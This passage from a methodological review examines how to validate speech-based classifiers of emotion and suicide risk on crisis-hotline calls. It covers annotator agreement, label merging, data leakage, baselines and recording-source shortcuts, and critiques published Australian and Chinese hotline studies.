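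Some disagreement between annotators comes from poor instructions, and readers often can't tell how much. *Switchboard-Affect* (2025), which adds emotion labels to recorded everyday conversations, criticises an earlier set of labels for similar recordings because its makers did not say how they instructed annotators or whether more than one labelled each clip. A validator should ask for the written instructions as well as the kappa.

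### What merging the votes does to the task

Most classifiers need one target per segment, so researchers have to merge the votes. Suppose five listeners label three clips:

| Votes | Majority vote | Union of labels | Label distribution | Keep only if four of five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sad | sad | sad | sad 100% | sad |
| 3 sad, 2 despair | sad | sad and despair | sad 60%, despair 40% | dropped |
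| 2 sad, 2 despair, 1 neutral | no label | sad, despair and neutral | sad 40%, despair 40%, neutral 20% | dropped |

Four of the fifteen votes were for despair, but despair appears nowhere in the majority labels, so a classifier trained on those labels would never learn it. With the union, a classifier has to predict every emotion that anyone heard, and one listener's vote counts as much as five listeners' votes. The distribution keeps the proportions, but the classifier then has to predict how a group of listeners would divide their votes.

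The strictest rule keeps only clips on which all annotators agreed, and scores on these clips are bound to look better. *Detecting Emotion Primitives from Speech and their use in discerning Categorical Emotions* (2020) grouped the MSP-Podcast test clips by the share of annotators who chose the most-chosen emotion. The model's scores varied with that share, most for valence.

Researchers often drop clips without drawing attention to it. Tests on IEMOCAP commonly use only neutral, happy, sad and angry turns. This excludes the roughly one quarter of turns that have no majority label, then the turns that listeners labelled as frustrated, which are about a quarter of the rest. By the published percentages, about 55% of all turns remain if researchers count excitement as happiness, and about 45% if they don't. In the first case, a classifier that gets 80% of the remaining turns right has correctly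 labelled about 44% of all turns. Its accuracy on the excluded turns is unknown, and for those without a majority label it isn't clear what a right answer would be. A tool in a live service can't skip any of the excluded kinds of turn.

Almost 80% of the segments in the emergency-call study were neutral, so to balance the classes, the researchers excluded every caller whose segments were all neutral. This reduced the number of callers from 807 to 485. The exclusion is reasonable for training a classifier, but a test on the remaining callers doesn't show how often the tool would wrongly detect fear or anger in the 322 who expressed neither. On a hotline, callers who sound neutral throughout could include people who are numb or hiding their distress.

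### What wrong labels do to a measured score

Label noise also distorts the score itself. Take two categories, negative and non-negative, and assume for now that each segment has a true answer. Let a be the share of segments the classifier gets right and e the share of labels that are wrong. The classifier matches the label when both are right or when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, measured accuracy is

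a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A two-category classifier that is 90% accurate, tested on labels that are 20% wrong, scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A perfect classifier would score 0.80. With more than two categories the second term shrinks, because the classifier and the label can both be wrong and still disagree.

The independence assumption is doing a lot of work here. Call c the share of segments on which the classifier and the label are both wrong. Measured accuracy with two categories is then a − e + 2c, whatever the relationship between the errors:

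| Classifier truly right | Labels wrong | How the errors overlap | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | independent | 74% |
| 90% | 20% | every classifier error is on a mislabelled segment | 90% |
| 80% | 20% | independent | 68% |
| 80% | 20% | on exactly the same segments | 100% |

When the same people label the training and test data, both sets are likely to contain the same errors. If annotators tend to mark flat, exhausted voices as non-negative, the classifier learns to do the same and scores higher on the test for doing so. Annotators with a consistent bias can therefore produce a better score than annotators who make random mistakes.

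The best accuracy on the Beijing hotline's two-way task was 77%. If 10% of the labels were wrong and the classifier's errors were independent of the label errors, its true accuracy would be about 84%. It would be 67% if the classifier were wrong on every mislabelled example, and 87% if it were right on all of them. Narrowing that range requires knowing how reliable the labels are.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of e. If two annotators err independently at the same rate e, and the two categories are equally common, kappa equals (1 − 2e)². A kappa of 0.42 would then mean that each annotator is wrong about 18% of the time, and that a majority vote of three such annotators is wrong about 8% of the time. But annotators who share a bias agree with each other, so the error estimated from kappa is too low, and the same bias inflates the classifier's score. Detecting the bias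 requires a different group of annotators, ideally with different training and from a different service, to label some of the test segments.

### Emotion labels on the Beijing hotline

Shen and colleagues built the list of emotion words for these calls because the existing sets of labelled speech had no categories related to suicide. Ten people working in suicide prevention nominated words and then agreed on eleven: despair, sadness, psychological distress, guilt, confusion, helplessness, resentment, fear, numbness, anxiety and grievance. Each word also covers related feelings. Despair includes hopelessness and feeling trapped, and helplessness includes loneliness. Four of the ten were interns, and only two had more than six years' experience in the field.

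To test reliability, seven trained researchers each labelled 129 segments with at most one of eleven emotion words per segment. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, which the researchers call moderate in the text and good in the abstract. That is respectable for seven raters using words that overlap in meaning, but all the segments came from two calls, which can't represent a hotline's range of voices, accents and moods. A single figure also doesn't show which words caused the disagreement.

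The evidence that the words are related to suicide is mixed. Part of it comes from a questionnaire in which 201 clinicians and students rated how closely each word was associated with suicidal behaviour. A single factor explained 48% of the variation in their answers. The respondents did not rate any speech, so the results show only what they believe about the words.

In the other part, three researchers labelled each of 63 calls without knowing what had happened to the caller, and the team calculated how often each emotion label occurred per 100 segments. Among the 54 callers with a risk score, the frequency of despair correlated 0.54 with the score, helplessness 0.45, sadness 0.37 and numbness 0.35. Fear and anxiety did not correlate significantly with it. However, the labellers heard the same conversation that the counsellor had scored. If a caller described a suicide plan, both the despair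 label and the risk score may reflect that description, so the correlation is weak evidence about tone of voice.

Using later suicide attempts as the outcome avoids that overlap. Of the 48 callers whom the hotline reached again, 20 had attempted suicide within 12 months. Only numbness differed significantly between the groups, with a median of 2.8 labels per 100 segments among those who attempted suicide and 1.1 among the rest (P = 0.049). For despair, P was 0.10. The team ran eleven such tests. If the emotion labels were unrelated to later attempts and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would still be about 43%. Numbness is worth testing again in a larger group, particularly since common emotion lists leave it out.

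Chen, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Speech Sentiment Analysis in Chinese Psychological Support Hotlines*, used the same eleven emotions, allowing for translation, on a much larger dataset. It contains 20,630 segments from 105 callers, which Wang and colleagues later reused. Each segment's final label included every emotion that any of the three experts chose. Chen, Song and colleagues do not report any measure of agreement between the experts, so the closest available figure for this hotline is the 0.42 from two calls.

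Taking the union of the experts' labels probably matters most for rare emotions. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 segments, 100 are truly despairing. Each of three experts independently recognises 60 of the 100 and wrongly hears despair in 0.5% of the other segments. The union then catches 94 of the 100 but adds about 148 false labels, so only 39% of the despair labels are right. A majority vote would catch 65 and add about one false label. The union here marks 2.4% of segments as despair, close to the 2.2% in the Beijing data. The Beijing experts may have been far more careful, but nobody can check this without their separate votes.

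On the two-way task, negative or non-negative, the best model reached an F1 of 77%. On the eleven emotions the best result was 41.7%, from the largest version of Whisper:

| Emotion | Segments with the label | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 5,662 | 57% |
| Pain | 2,102 | 39% |
| Grievance | 1,384 | 25% |
| Confusion | 1,224 | 33% |
| Resentment | 1,128 | 15% |
| Helplessness | 1,089 | 5% |
| Anxiety | 962 | 36% |
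| Guilt | 561 | 23% |
| Numbness | 509 | 30% |
| Despair | 461 | 26% |
| Fear | 191 | 35% |

The 41.7% is an average weighted towards common emotions, and sadness accounts for over a third of all the labels. The unweighted average of the eleven scores is about 29%. The model missed about two thirds of the emotions the experts had marked (recall was 33%). Low scores are common on detailed emotion tasks. For example, the best team in the Odyssey Speech Emotion Challenge, a public competition with eight emotions, reached a macro F1 of about 0.35.

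Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results mainly to small samples, and sadness does have both the most data and the best score. But sample size can't explain why helplessness scored 5% with 1,089 segments while fear scored 35% with 191. Helplessness may show more in what callers say than in how they sound. In one error the researchers examined, the caller's tone was calm, and the model detected nothing where the experts had marked confusion and helplessness. If the experts were labelling the words, a model that relies mainly on sound could not be expected to match their labels.

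In another case the model predicted guilt, which no expert had marked. This was scored as an error, although the researchers thought on reflection that the prediction was reasonable. Short segments probably add to the problem, since 35% lasted three seconds or less.

In the table of per-emotion results, HuBERT and the small version of Whisper have identical F1 scores, to two decimal places, for eight of the eleven emotions. Two different models would almost never match this closely, so some of those figures are probably a copying error. The scores for the largest Whisper model don't show this pattern.

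These results are discouraging for a tool meant to detect suicide risk. Despair had the strongest link to the hotline's risk score in the earlier study, but the best model here scored 26% on it. The 77% score for negative speech is much higher but much less informative, because the negative label covers annoyed callers as well as despairing ones.

### Mixing actors with callers

The model by Nfissi and colleagues seems to do far better on a similar problem. It sorts speech segments of varying length into four classes: angry, neutral, sad, and a combined class of fearful, concerned or worried. It also takes into account what came before each moment. According to Hospital News' *Can AI speech analysis assess and prevent potential suicide?*, it correctly identified 82% of the fearful segments, 78% of the neutral, 77% of the sad and 72% of the angry ones.

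Those percentages come from a mix of hotline recordings and acted clips. The researchers added the clips because the recordings contained too few angry and fearful segments. Trained researchers or the actors themselves supplied the labels, so "angry" in this dataset can mean either that a listener heard anger or that an actor meant to convey it.

The model did best on the professionally recorded segments, almost certainly those recorded by actors, with scores from 78% for sad to 100% for angry. New Atlas' *AI voice analysis gives suicide hotline workers an emotional dashboard* attributed these higher scores to the real calls, which contradicts the Hospital News account.

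The pooled and acted scores together say something about the hotline calls. For sadness the two are nearly equal (77% and 78%), so the hotline score must be similar unless actors supplied nearly all the sad clips. For anger they are far apart:

| Share of angry test clips from actors | Hotline score implied by 72% overall and 100% on actors |
|---|---|
| 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 60% | 30% |

The researchers added actors because real anger was rare, so the actors' share may well be high. If so, the model could be missing more than half of the angry callers, despite the published figure of 72%.

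A mixture like this also gives the classifier a shortcut. When most angry clips come from a studio and most neutral ones from a telephone line, the classifier can score well on a test set with the same mixture by telling studio recordings from telephone recordings. The perfect score on acted anger is consistent with such a shortcut, although actors also tend to make anger easy to hear. Two simple checks are to report results for the hotline segments separately and to test whether the model can tell the two sources apart within one emotion.

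The sample is also small, at 999 segments according to Chen and colleagues. If a fifth of them formed the test set, each emotion had about 50 test clips, so misclassifying one clip lowered the accuracy for that emotion by about two percentage points.

A later paper by the same team, *Learnable Fractional Superlets with a Spectro-Temporal Emotion Encoder for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Nfissi, Bouachir and colleagues, 2026), tests hotline recordings as a separate dataset. It replaces the usual fixed method of splitting sound into frequencies with one that the model adjusts during training. *Université TÉLUQ AI Breakthrough*, an article on the careers website Academic Jobs, gives the model's accuracy as 76.9% on five emotions in the crisis calls and 87.5% on four emotions in IEMOCAP. The crisis-call figure is more relevant to a hotline, and a kappa for the five hotline labels would make it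 much easier to interpret.

### Learning from disagreement

Disagreement between annotators is sometimes error, as when a tired annotator presses the wrong button, and the discussion so far has treated all of it that way. But a caller can be sad and resentful at once, and two attentive listeners may each notice a different one of those emotions. Chen and colleagues found that 43% of the segments with an emotion label had more than one label, though some of that overlap comes from merging three experts' labels.

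They propose reducing annotators' subjectivity and defining the emotions more sharply. Other researchers prefer to keep the disagreement and train on it. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* takes this second approach and accounts for both the subjectivity of annotators and the ambiguity of emotions.

The simplest method is the soft label, which trains the model on the distribution of listeners' votes. Suppose three of five listeners hear sadness and two hear no particular emotion. With a majority label the target is "sad", and the usual training penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) is 0.51 if the model gives "sad" a probability of 60% and 0.01 if it gives 99%. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty about a clip on which the listeners disagreed. With a soft label the penalty is averaged over the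 votes, which gives 0.67 at 60% and 1.85 at 99%, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the split in the votes.

Majority labels for such clips are also unstable. If 60% of all listeners would hear sadness and 40% would not, most of a five-person panel will still choose "not sad" about 32% of the time. The soft label has the same sampling problem in a milder form. With five listeners, the standard error of that 60% is about 22 percentage points. With three experts, the number on the Beijing project, the share who hear a given emotion can only be none, a third, two thirds or all.

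Another method models each annotator separately. *The Whole Is Bigger Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2024) applies this to a set of improvised scenes with 1,434 crowd workers in the training data and an average of 7.2 ratings per clip. The researchers split the data so that everyone who rated validation or test clips had also rated at least one training clip, which means the results don't show how well the model predicts a new annotator's ratings. This approach might be easier for hotlines than for crowdsourced projects, because a few experts each label thousands of segments, giving the model plenty of data on each expert. It requires the hotline to store each expert's labels separately before merging them.

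The measured gain from either method depends on the test labels. If researchers train on distributions but test on majority labels with the disputed clips removed, the test excludes the clips on which the method was supposed to help. A fairer test keeps every clip and measures how close the predicted split is to the split among listeners. For rare emotions, it also needs more listeners than usual. If one counsellor in five would hear despair in a segment, about half of all three-person panels would include no one who hears it (0.8³ = 0.51), and the segment would be recorded as having no despair.

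## Testing a classifier within one set of recordings

Once a validator has labeled recordings, the easiest test is to train a classifier on some of them and try it on the rest. This internal test can show that a tool doesn't work, but not that it will work on another hotline, and researchers can easily inflate the result by accident. The safeguards below are in the order a validator needs them. Two studies of suicide-related calls, one from Australia and one from northwest China, show how much these safeguards matter.

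### Splitting by speaker

A speaker-independent split puts all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. Shuffling the segments and holding back a fifth for testing puts nearly everyone in both sets. With almost 200 segments per caller, as in the Beijing data, a classifier could learn which label goes with which voice and repeat it in the test. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training and inflates its score.

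Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how accuracy changes when the test speakers also appear in the training data. They used DAIC-WOZ, a set of interviews with 189 people, 56 of whom scored in the depressed range on a questionnaire. The test set was 714 speech segments, half of those from 38 people. One training set contained 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. The second replaced 714 of those segments with the other half of the test speakers' segments. A wav2vec 2.0 model classified 58.7% of the test segments correctly when trained only on other people, and 97.7% when its training set included the test speakers.

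The 58.7% is only about four percentage points above the roughly 55% that always guessing the larger class would have scored. Another model in the study appears to have done this. It scored exactly 54.76%, with an F1 of 0.7077, under both conditions. A model gets those two scores if it puts all 714 segments in one class and 391 of them belong there.

Yeh and colleagues also penalised the model during training for keeping information that identifies the speaker. When the same speakers appeared in the training and test sets, the model's ability to identify them fell from 91% to 67%, but its accuracy on depression was still 95%. On unseen speakers, its accuracy on depression was 62%, so the penalty does not replace a split that keeps each speaker in only one set. Each person gave only one interview, so a speaker's training and test clips also shared a room, a microphone and a day, which may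 explain some of the higher accuracy with overlapping speakers.

Published studies often have the same people in their training and test data, or don't report enough to rule it out. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, cite a review by Danylenko and Unold of 66 studies of depression. At least six had this overlap, and another sixteen described their methods in too little detail to tell.

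Putting segments from the same caller in both the training and test sets probably inflates results more for risk than for emotion. A caller usually has one risk label for the whole call, so a classifier that recognises her voice can repeat the label it learned in training. But her emotions change from segment to segment, so the classifier can learn only her usual mood from recognising her.

Hotline callers are anonymous and some phone more than once, so a split by call can still put the same person in both the training and test sets. Hotlines should group calls by phone number where they are allowed to. New recordings don't solve this problem if they come from the same people. *Acoustic Analysis of Speech for Screening for Suicide Risk* covers 348 recordings of 104 patients, made at intervals over a year. The model was developed on recordings from the first two months after recruitment, and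 its "external validation" used recordings from two to four months after recruitment. This tests whether the model holds up over time within one study, which is less than "external validation" usually means.

### Keeping every choice inside the training data

Before training a classifier, researchers usually select the most useful features and scale them to a common range. Later, they choose a cut-off above which a score counts as high risk. If the test recordings influence any of these choices, test data has also leaked, and the classifier's measured performance will tend to be too high.

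Selecting features before setting aside test clips inflates accuracy most when there are thousands of features and few recordings. Suppose a researcher has 273 clips, about half of them high-risk, and 6,373 features that are all random numbers. She keeps the 50 features that differ most between the two groups, then sets aside a fifth of the clips for testing. Each of the 50 features differs between the groups by about 0.36 standard deviations by chance. The test clips also show this difference because she used them to pick the features. If the features are independent, adding them up separates the groups by 0.36 × √50, or about 2.5 standard deviations, and the classifier gets about 90% of the test clips right, though it would get only about 50% of new clips right.

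Cross-validation doesn't by itself keep information about the test speakers out of feature selection. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the speakers into five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until every group has been the test group. They have to repeat feature selection in each round, using only that round's training speakers. If they select features once on all the speakers and then cross-validate, the test speakers have already influenced which features the classifier uses.

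Scaling usually leaks less, but its averages should also come from the training speakers. Scaling each call by its own average avoids this leak, although a tool that has to work during the call doesn't have the whole call's average yet. A cut-off chosen to suit the test speakers best will look better on them than on anyone else.

### Scoring people and reporting intervals

Scoring a classifier per segment gives more weight to people who talk more. In a test with ten callers, one might contribute 320 segments, all classified correctly, while the other nine contribute 20 each. If the classifier gets every segment right for four of those nine and every segment wrong for the other five, it is right on 400 of 500 segments (80%) but on only five of ten callers. A hotline has to make decisions about callers, so validators should report accuracy per caller as well as per segment.

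They should also report how uncertain the score is. For a share p measured on n independent cases, the Wilson method gives this interval, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a tool finds 16 of 21 high-risk cases, its sensitivity is 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.89. If it finds 76 of 100, the interval narrows to 0.67 to 0.83. The sample size should be the number of people, because ten segments from one caller are far from equivalent to ten independent cases.

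Small test sets also make rankings of models unreliable. Ishikawa and Duke trained 96 versions of a depression classifier on an extended version of DAIC-WOZ, whose official test set has 56 people. The version that did best on the test set ranked 41st in cross-validation on the other 219 people. They then drew 4,000 samples of 56 people from the test set, with replacement. That version came first in 32% of the samples, and its rank varied from about 1st to 19th. The best score among several models on such a test set is therefore partly luck. Cross-validation over all the speakers makes better use of a small dataset, because it tests on every person once.

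### Simple baselines and the recording source

A baseline shows how much of a classifier's score can be achieved without analysing distress. The simplest baseline always predicts the larger class. Others use only the caller's sex and age, or only where the recording came from. Each should use the same training and test split and the same measures as the classifier, so that the difference in their scores is what the voice adds.

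A separate baseline should measure how well the recording source alone predicts the label, because a classifier can pick up differences in microphones and rooms as well as voices. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that detected Alzheimer's disease with 98.9% accuracy using only the silences in the Pitt corpus, a widely used set of recordings of people with and without dementia. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.) A model trained on the participants' speech classified them with 83% accuracy from the interviewer's speech. After the researchers reduced the background noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 63% on the silences and from 97% to 82% on the full recordings. On Mandarin recordings from a hospital in Shanghai,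 accuracy on the silences was 57%, close to guessing.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, repeated the test on five other clinical datasets. The clearest result comes from recordings of people who stutter, some made in a clinic and some at a university. A classifier given only the silences predicted the recording site with an F1 of 0.89.

Jouaiti and Ma's result for depression is harder to interpret. On the extended DAIC interviews, one set of features gave an F1 of 0.74 for the full recordings, for the silences and for the first second, when the participant usually hadn't begun to speak. The equal scores look like a sign of a shortcut, but the classifier may instead have learned little from any of the three. By their counts, 209 of the 275 participants were not depressed, so a rule that called nobody depressed would score about 0.66 on their measure.

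Noise removal isn't a reliable fix either, since it lowered some of the silence-only scores and raised others. The silence test is still worth running for a hotline because it takes little extra work and a high score is a clear warning. Suicidal speakers may pause for longer, so the test should use the sound of the silences and leave out their length.

### Clear-cut cases and spectrum bias

Researchers often test on people who are obviously at risk and people who obviously aren't, leaving out everyone in between. The resulting accuracy is higher than a service that sees all of them could expect, a problem called spectrum bias. Several studies of suicidal speech used a set of interviews, described by Iyer and Meyer, with 30 adolescents who came to an emergency department with suicidal thoughts or behaviour and 30 who came with orthopaedic injuries. A classifier that separates these groups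 may be detecting depression, exhaustion or the subject of the conversation. Clinicians need to know whether it can distinguish suicidal adolescents from those who are equally distressed but not suicidal.

It is reasonable to test a tool on clear-cut cases first, since one that fails on them is unlikely to work on harder ones. But it is misleading to quote the score from those cases as if it applied to all callers.

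### The Australian hotline study

Iyer and colleagues reported the strongest results for suicide-related calls. Their classifier correctly labelled 99.85% of 470,032 speech frames as low or imminent risk, with an AUC of 1.0. The calls were noisy phone recordings, which other teams have struggled to classify.

Counting frames makes the evidence look larger than it is. Each frame lasts 40 milliseconds and overlaps the next by half, and all of them come from 281 calls. All 700 errors came from one caller. A classifier that judged each frame separately would be unlikely to get every frame right for 280 people and make errors only on frames from one. But Iyer and colleagues averaged the frame probabilities for each caller, and if they then applied the caller's result to all of that caller's frames, they would get this pattern. If they did this, the classifier was right about 280 of 281 callers,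 including 76 of the 77 at imminent risk. Even if we accept that result, the interval for sensitivity is about 93% to 99.8%.

The researchers also removed 236 moderate-risk calls as not relevant to the study's aims, while keeping 204 low-risk calls. A live tool would have to score moderate-risk callers too. If it flagged a third of the 236, it would raise about 79 false alarms alongside the 76 correct ones, and its precision would drop from nearly perfect to about 49%.

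Before the analysis, the researchers dropped 73% of frames as silent. This removes some background noise, but also pauses. In Iyer and Meyer's review, speech timing had the highest median accuracy of any feature type (85.5%, from only three studies), and pauses were longer among people at high risk. The classifier therefore probably lost useful information, which makes a perfect score more surprising.

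The published counts contain mistakes. The team collected 532 calls and removed 236, which leaves 296, but the analysis covers 281. Removing the silent frames leaves 469,332, the same number that Iyer and colleagues report as correctly classified out of 470,032. Someone probably added the 700 misclassified frames to a total that already included them. This has a negligible effect on the 99.85% accuracy, but such mistakes make it harder to trust the parts of the analysis that the article describes only briefly.

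**Predictors and cut-off.** The team used all the calls to reduce 36 voice measures to 12, and then to 11, before running leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one caller at a time and trains on the rest. They also chose the cut-off from the results for the held-out callers. Both steps leak information from the test callers, but neither explains a perfect score. Selecting from only 36 measures can't have inflated the results nearly as much as selection did in the random-number example, and the cut-off doesn't affect the AUC.

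Fifteen of the calls came from the 000 emergency line in Canberra, and all fifteen were in the imminent-risk group. A classifier could identify about a fifth of that group from the sound of the emergency line alone. This can't fully explain the classifier's results, because the other 62 imminent-risk calls came from the same service as the low-risk calls, and the one caller the classifier missed had phoned the emergency line. Repeating the test without the fifteen calls would show how much they contributed.

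Before building the classifier, the team fitted a regression with nearly the same voice measures, and it explained 12% of the variance in risk between segments. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.72 for one segment. Averaging over the roughly 11 segments per call would raise the AUC to about 0.83, assuming a within-person correlation of 0.31, the value the team used to plan its other study of these helplines. It would be about 0.97 if segments from one caller were unrelated apart from the risk level, but a person's voice is much the same from one minute to the next. The regression already allowed for curved relationships, so the classifier's greater flexibility seems unlikely to raise the AUC from 0.83 to 1.0.

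**Random effects.** The regression gave each call its own intercept, a number that shifts all the predictions for that call up or down. Iyer and colleagues describe the classifier as combining "individual predictors and random components", so it probably had such intercepts too. Every call had a single risk label, so an intercept could give the right answer for every frame of a call in the training data. It should not help with a held-out caller, because the model has no intercept for someone who wasn't in the training data. The article doesn't explain how the classifier handled this or how much the intercepts contributed.

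The team's other study, *Using Vocal Characteristics To Classify Psychological Distress in Adult Helpline Callers* (Iyer, Nedeljkovic and Meyer, 2022), reports an AUC of 0.97. It used 120 calls from the same pool and the same type of classifier, again with leave-one-caller-out testing. The caller intercepts accounted for 68% of the reduction in error. Another 23% came from grouping the frames into two clusters, and only about 9% came directly from voice measures. The study's regression explained 15.5% of the variance.

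Adding the clusters raised accuracy from 75% to 94%, although the team calculated them from the same seven voice measures that the classifier already had. Clusters can help a classifier combine measures in new ways, but 19 points is a large gain from features that add no new information.

The intercepts should not have helped to classify held-out callers. If they didn't, the clusters and voice measures must have produced nearly all of that accuracy. Alternatively, the held-out callers' labelled frames may have helped to set those callers' intercepts, which would be leakage. Leakage would explain the near-perfect results in both studies, but the published descriptions don't show whether it happened.

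The first version of the suicide-risk paper adds to the doubt. In the abstract submitted in May 2022, Iyer and colleagues described a 60/20/20 split of the data (171,968 frames) into training, validation and test sets, with accuracy above 99.9% on each. The published version has leave-one-out testing and almost three times as many frames, yet the accuracy barely changed. If the original split was by frame, separating the callers should have greatly reduced accuracy, as it did for Yeh and colleagues. The stable result is less odd if the split was already by caller, but the abstract doesn't include this detail.

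The authors listed as limitations that they included no callers from minority groups or non-English-speaking backgrounds and did not control for age. They were also concerned about the caller the tool missed, who spoke calmly in a flat-to-neutral manner, and suggested that the tool may fail to recognise people who are already in the middle of an attempt. They did not discuss the missing moderate-risk calls or the intercepts as limitations.

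Su and colleagues objected that the Australian team analysed frames independently and had no separate test set. The second objection is only partly fair, since leave-one-out validation does test on held-out callers. A more useful check would be to refit the classifier without any caller term and repeat all the selection steps for each held-out caller. The recordings are confidential, so probably only the original team can do this.

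### The northwest China hotline study

Su and colleagues did several things better. They split the data 80:20 by call, tuned their models by cross-validation within the training set, and kept only the caller's audio channel. They reported modest results in enough detail for a reader to check them.

The paper does not report the size of the test set, but it can be inferred from the scores. Across eight models (four algorithms, each with basic and advanced features), sensitivity took only five values: 0.38, 0.43, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.76. The smallest number of high-risk clips that produces all five is 21. The next is 42, far too many for a test set of a fifth of the 273 clips. The earlier table of the random forest's results has 56 clips, but the model's scores fit a total of 55 or 57 just as well. The other models' accuracies fit 57 best, which means 36 low-risk clips. With that total, the random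 forest correctly left 27 of the 36 unflagged, a specificity of 0.75 (with 55 or 56 clips it would be 0.74).

Its sensitivity was 16 out of 21, with an interval, calculated earlier, of 0.55 to 0.89. The interval for its specificity is 0.59 to 0.86. Both intervals are too narrow, because the high-risk calls supplied about two clips each, so the 21 clips probably came from around ten callers. If the classifier always got the clips from one call all right or all wrong, the interval for sensitivity would be roughly 0.45 to 0.92.

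Two rows in the results can't be right as printed:

| Model, advanced features | Accuracy | Sensitivity | F1 reported | F1 implied by the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

Logistic regression found 10 of the 21 high-risk clips. An F1 of 0.24 would also require about 52 false alarms, but there were only 36 low-risk clips. The support vector machine's F1 would require 70 false alarms. Both F1 scores are probably calculation or copying errors, and they make the random forest look further ahead of the other models than it was.

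The study also reported the callers' sex and age, which is enough to build baselines. Male callers supplied 47% of the high-risk clips and 34% of the low-risk ones. Callers aged 12 to 18 supplied 43% of the high-risk clips and 26% of the low-risk ones. The table compares rules based on sex or age alone, calculated on all 273 clips, with the models' reconstructed results on the test clips. The last column averages sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 50%.

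| Rule or model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Flag every male caller | 47% | 66% | 56% |
| Flag every caller aged 12–18 | 43% | 74% | 59% |
| Support vector machine, basic features | 62% | 42% | 52% |
| Support vector machine, advanced features | 43% | 67% | 55% |
| Logistic regression, advanced features | 48% | 69% | 59% |
| Extreme gradient boosting, advanced features | 62% | 64% | 63% |
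| Random forest, advanced features | 76% | 75% | 76% |

The scores for the sex and age rules are slightly too high because the rules come from the same clips used to test them. Even so, the rules match or beat most of the models. Flagging nobody would have given a plain accuracy of 63% on the test clips, as good as every model except the random forest.

The random forest performs much better than the baselines, so sex and age alone are unlikely to explain its result. They may still account for part of it, because a voice usually reveals both. Su and colleagues list the lack of control for sex and age among their limitations and say the subgroups were too small to analyse separately.

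It is unclear whether feature selection leaked information from the test clips. The researchers cut 6,373 features to 50 by ranking them by how much information each gave about the risk label. They describe this step before the split and don't state that it used only the training clips. If it used all 273 clips, the 75% accuracy is too high by an unknown amount. The other three algorithms used the same 50 features and did little better than the sex and age rules, so a leak as large as the one in the random-number example is unlikely, but a smaller one could have helped the random forest. The researchers also picked the best of eight models on the test set, which biases the accuracy somewhat further upward.

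The largest reservation is that Su and colleagues analysed only 164 of 525 suicide-related calls. They dropped calls if two raters disagreed on the risk level, the counsellor had not asked about plans or preparation, or the caller's answers were unclear. From the remaining calls, they used only the passages in which callers talked about suicide.

The researchers argue that accurate labels and relevant speech help a classifier learn, and that clean data allow a closer look at how well sound alone matches a careful clinical assessment. This is a fair argument for a first test of whether the voice carries any signal of risk. Label noise would have blurred the comparison, and researchers cannot score a tool on a call whose risk level is unknown.

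Counsellors probably most want help with the calls where the answers are unclear. If the random forest were right on 75% of the 164 clear calls and no better than guessing on the other 361, its accuracy over all 525 would be about 58%. The true figure could be higher or lower, and finding it would require another way to establish the risk of callers who gave unclear answers, such as a follow-up interview. Someone would also have to find the passages about suicide before the tool could be used, and on a live call that would be the counsellor, who has already heard what the caller said.

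## Testing on other speakers, languages and recording conditions

Su and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on calls to a single hotline, so its 75% accuracy could be much lower on another. External validation means testing a model, unchanged, on people and recordings from a different source. The features, the averages used for scaling and the cut-off have to stay the same too, because a service that adopts the tool receives them along with the classifier.

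Testing on later recordings of the same patients is easier. *Speech-based identification of suicide risk in patients with MDD* did this with depressed patients at a single centre, applying its original models to speech recorded four weeks later. Such a test doesn't show whether the model works on other patients.

### A ladder of tests

| Test | Example | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| New speakers | Callers to the same hotline whom the model has never heard | Pitch, accent, age, habits of speech |
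| New site | Another hotline in the same country | Counsellors' questions, the mix of callers, how raters judge risk |
| New channel | A phone app instead of a studio microphone | Bandwidth, compression, background noise |
| New language | A model trained on English, used on Mandarin calls | Rhythm, lexical tone, customs about showing emotion |
| New clinical group | A model trained on depressed patients, used on people with psychosis | Speed of speech, medication, the link between voice and risk |

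Speakers, languages and recording conditions usually change together. A hotline in another country has different speakers, raters and telephone networks, and often a different language, so a fall in accuracy there has no single obvious cause. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of cross-dataset comparisons of emotion recognition.

Researchers can test some changes in isolation. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) added noise at two levels to its test clips to compare scores on the same speech with and without it. *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* used recordings of people in Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia reading the same fable aloud, each in their own language. A hotline could similarly play studio recordings through a simulated phone line before testing on real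 calls.

### What changes in the sound

Men typically speak at around 110 to 130 Hz and women at around 200 Hz, with children higher still. A classifier that treats pitch above 180 Hz as agitation would miss a man whose voice rises from 110 to 150 Hz in fear, and would flag a relaxed woman speaking at 200 Hz. The man's pitch has risen by 36%, and the same rise would take the woman's to about 273 Hz. Children's shorter vocal tracts also raise their formants, and older voices tend to have more jitter. Accents shift formants too, by changing the vowels, and formants were among the features that best separated the groups of men in the study by France and colleagues.

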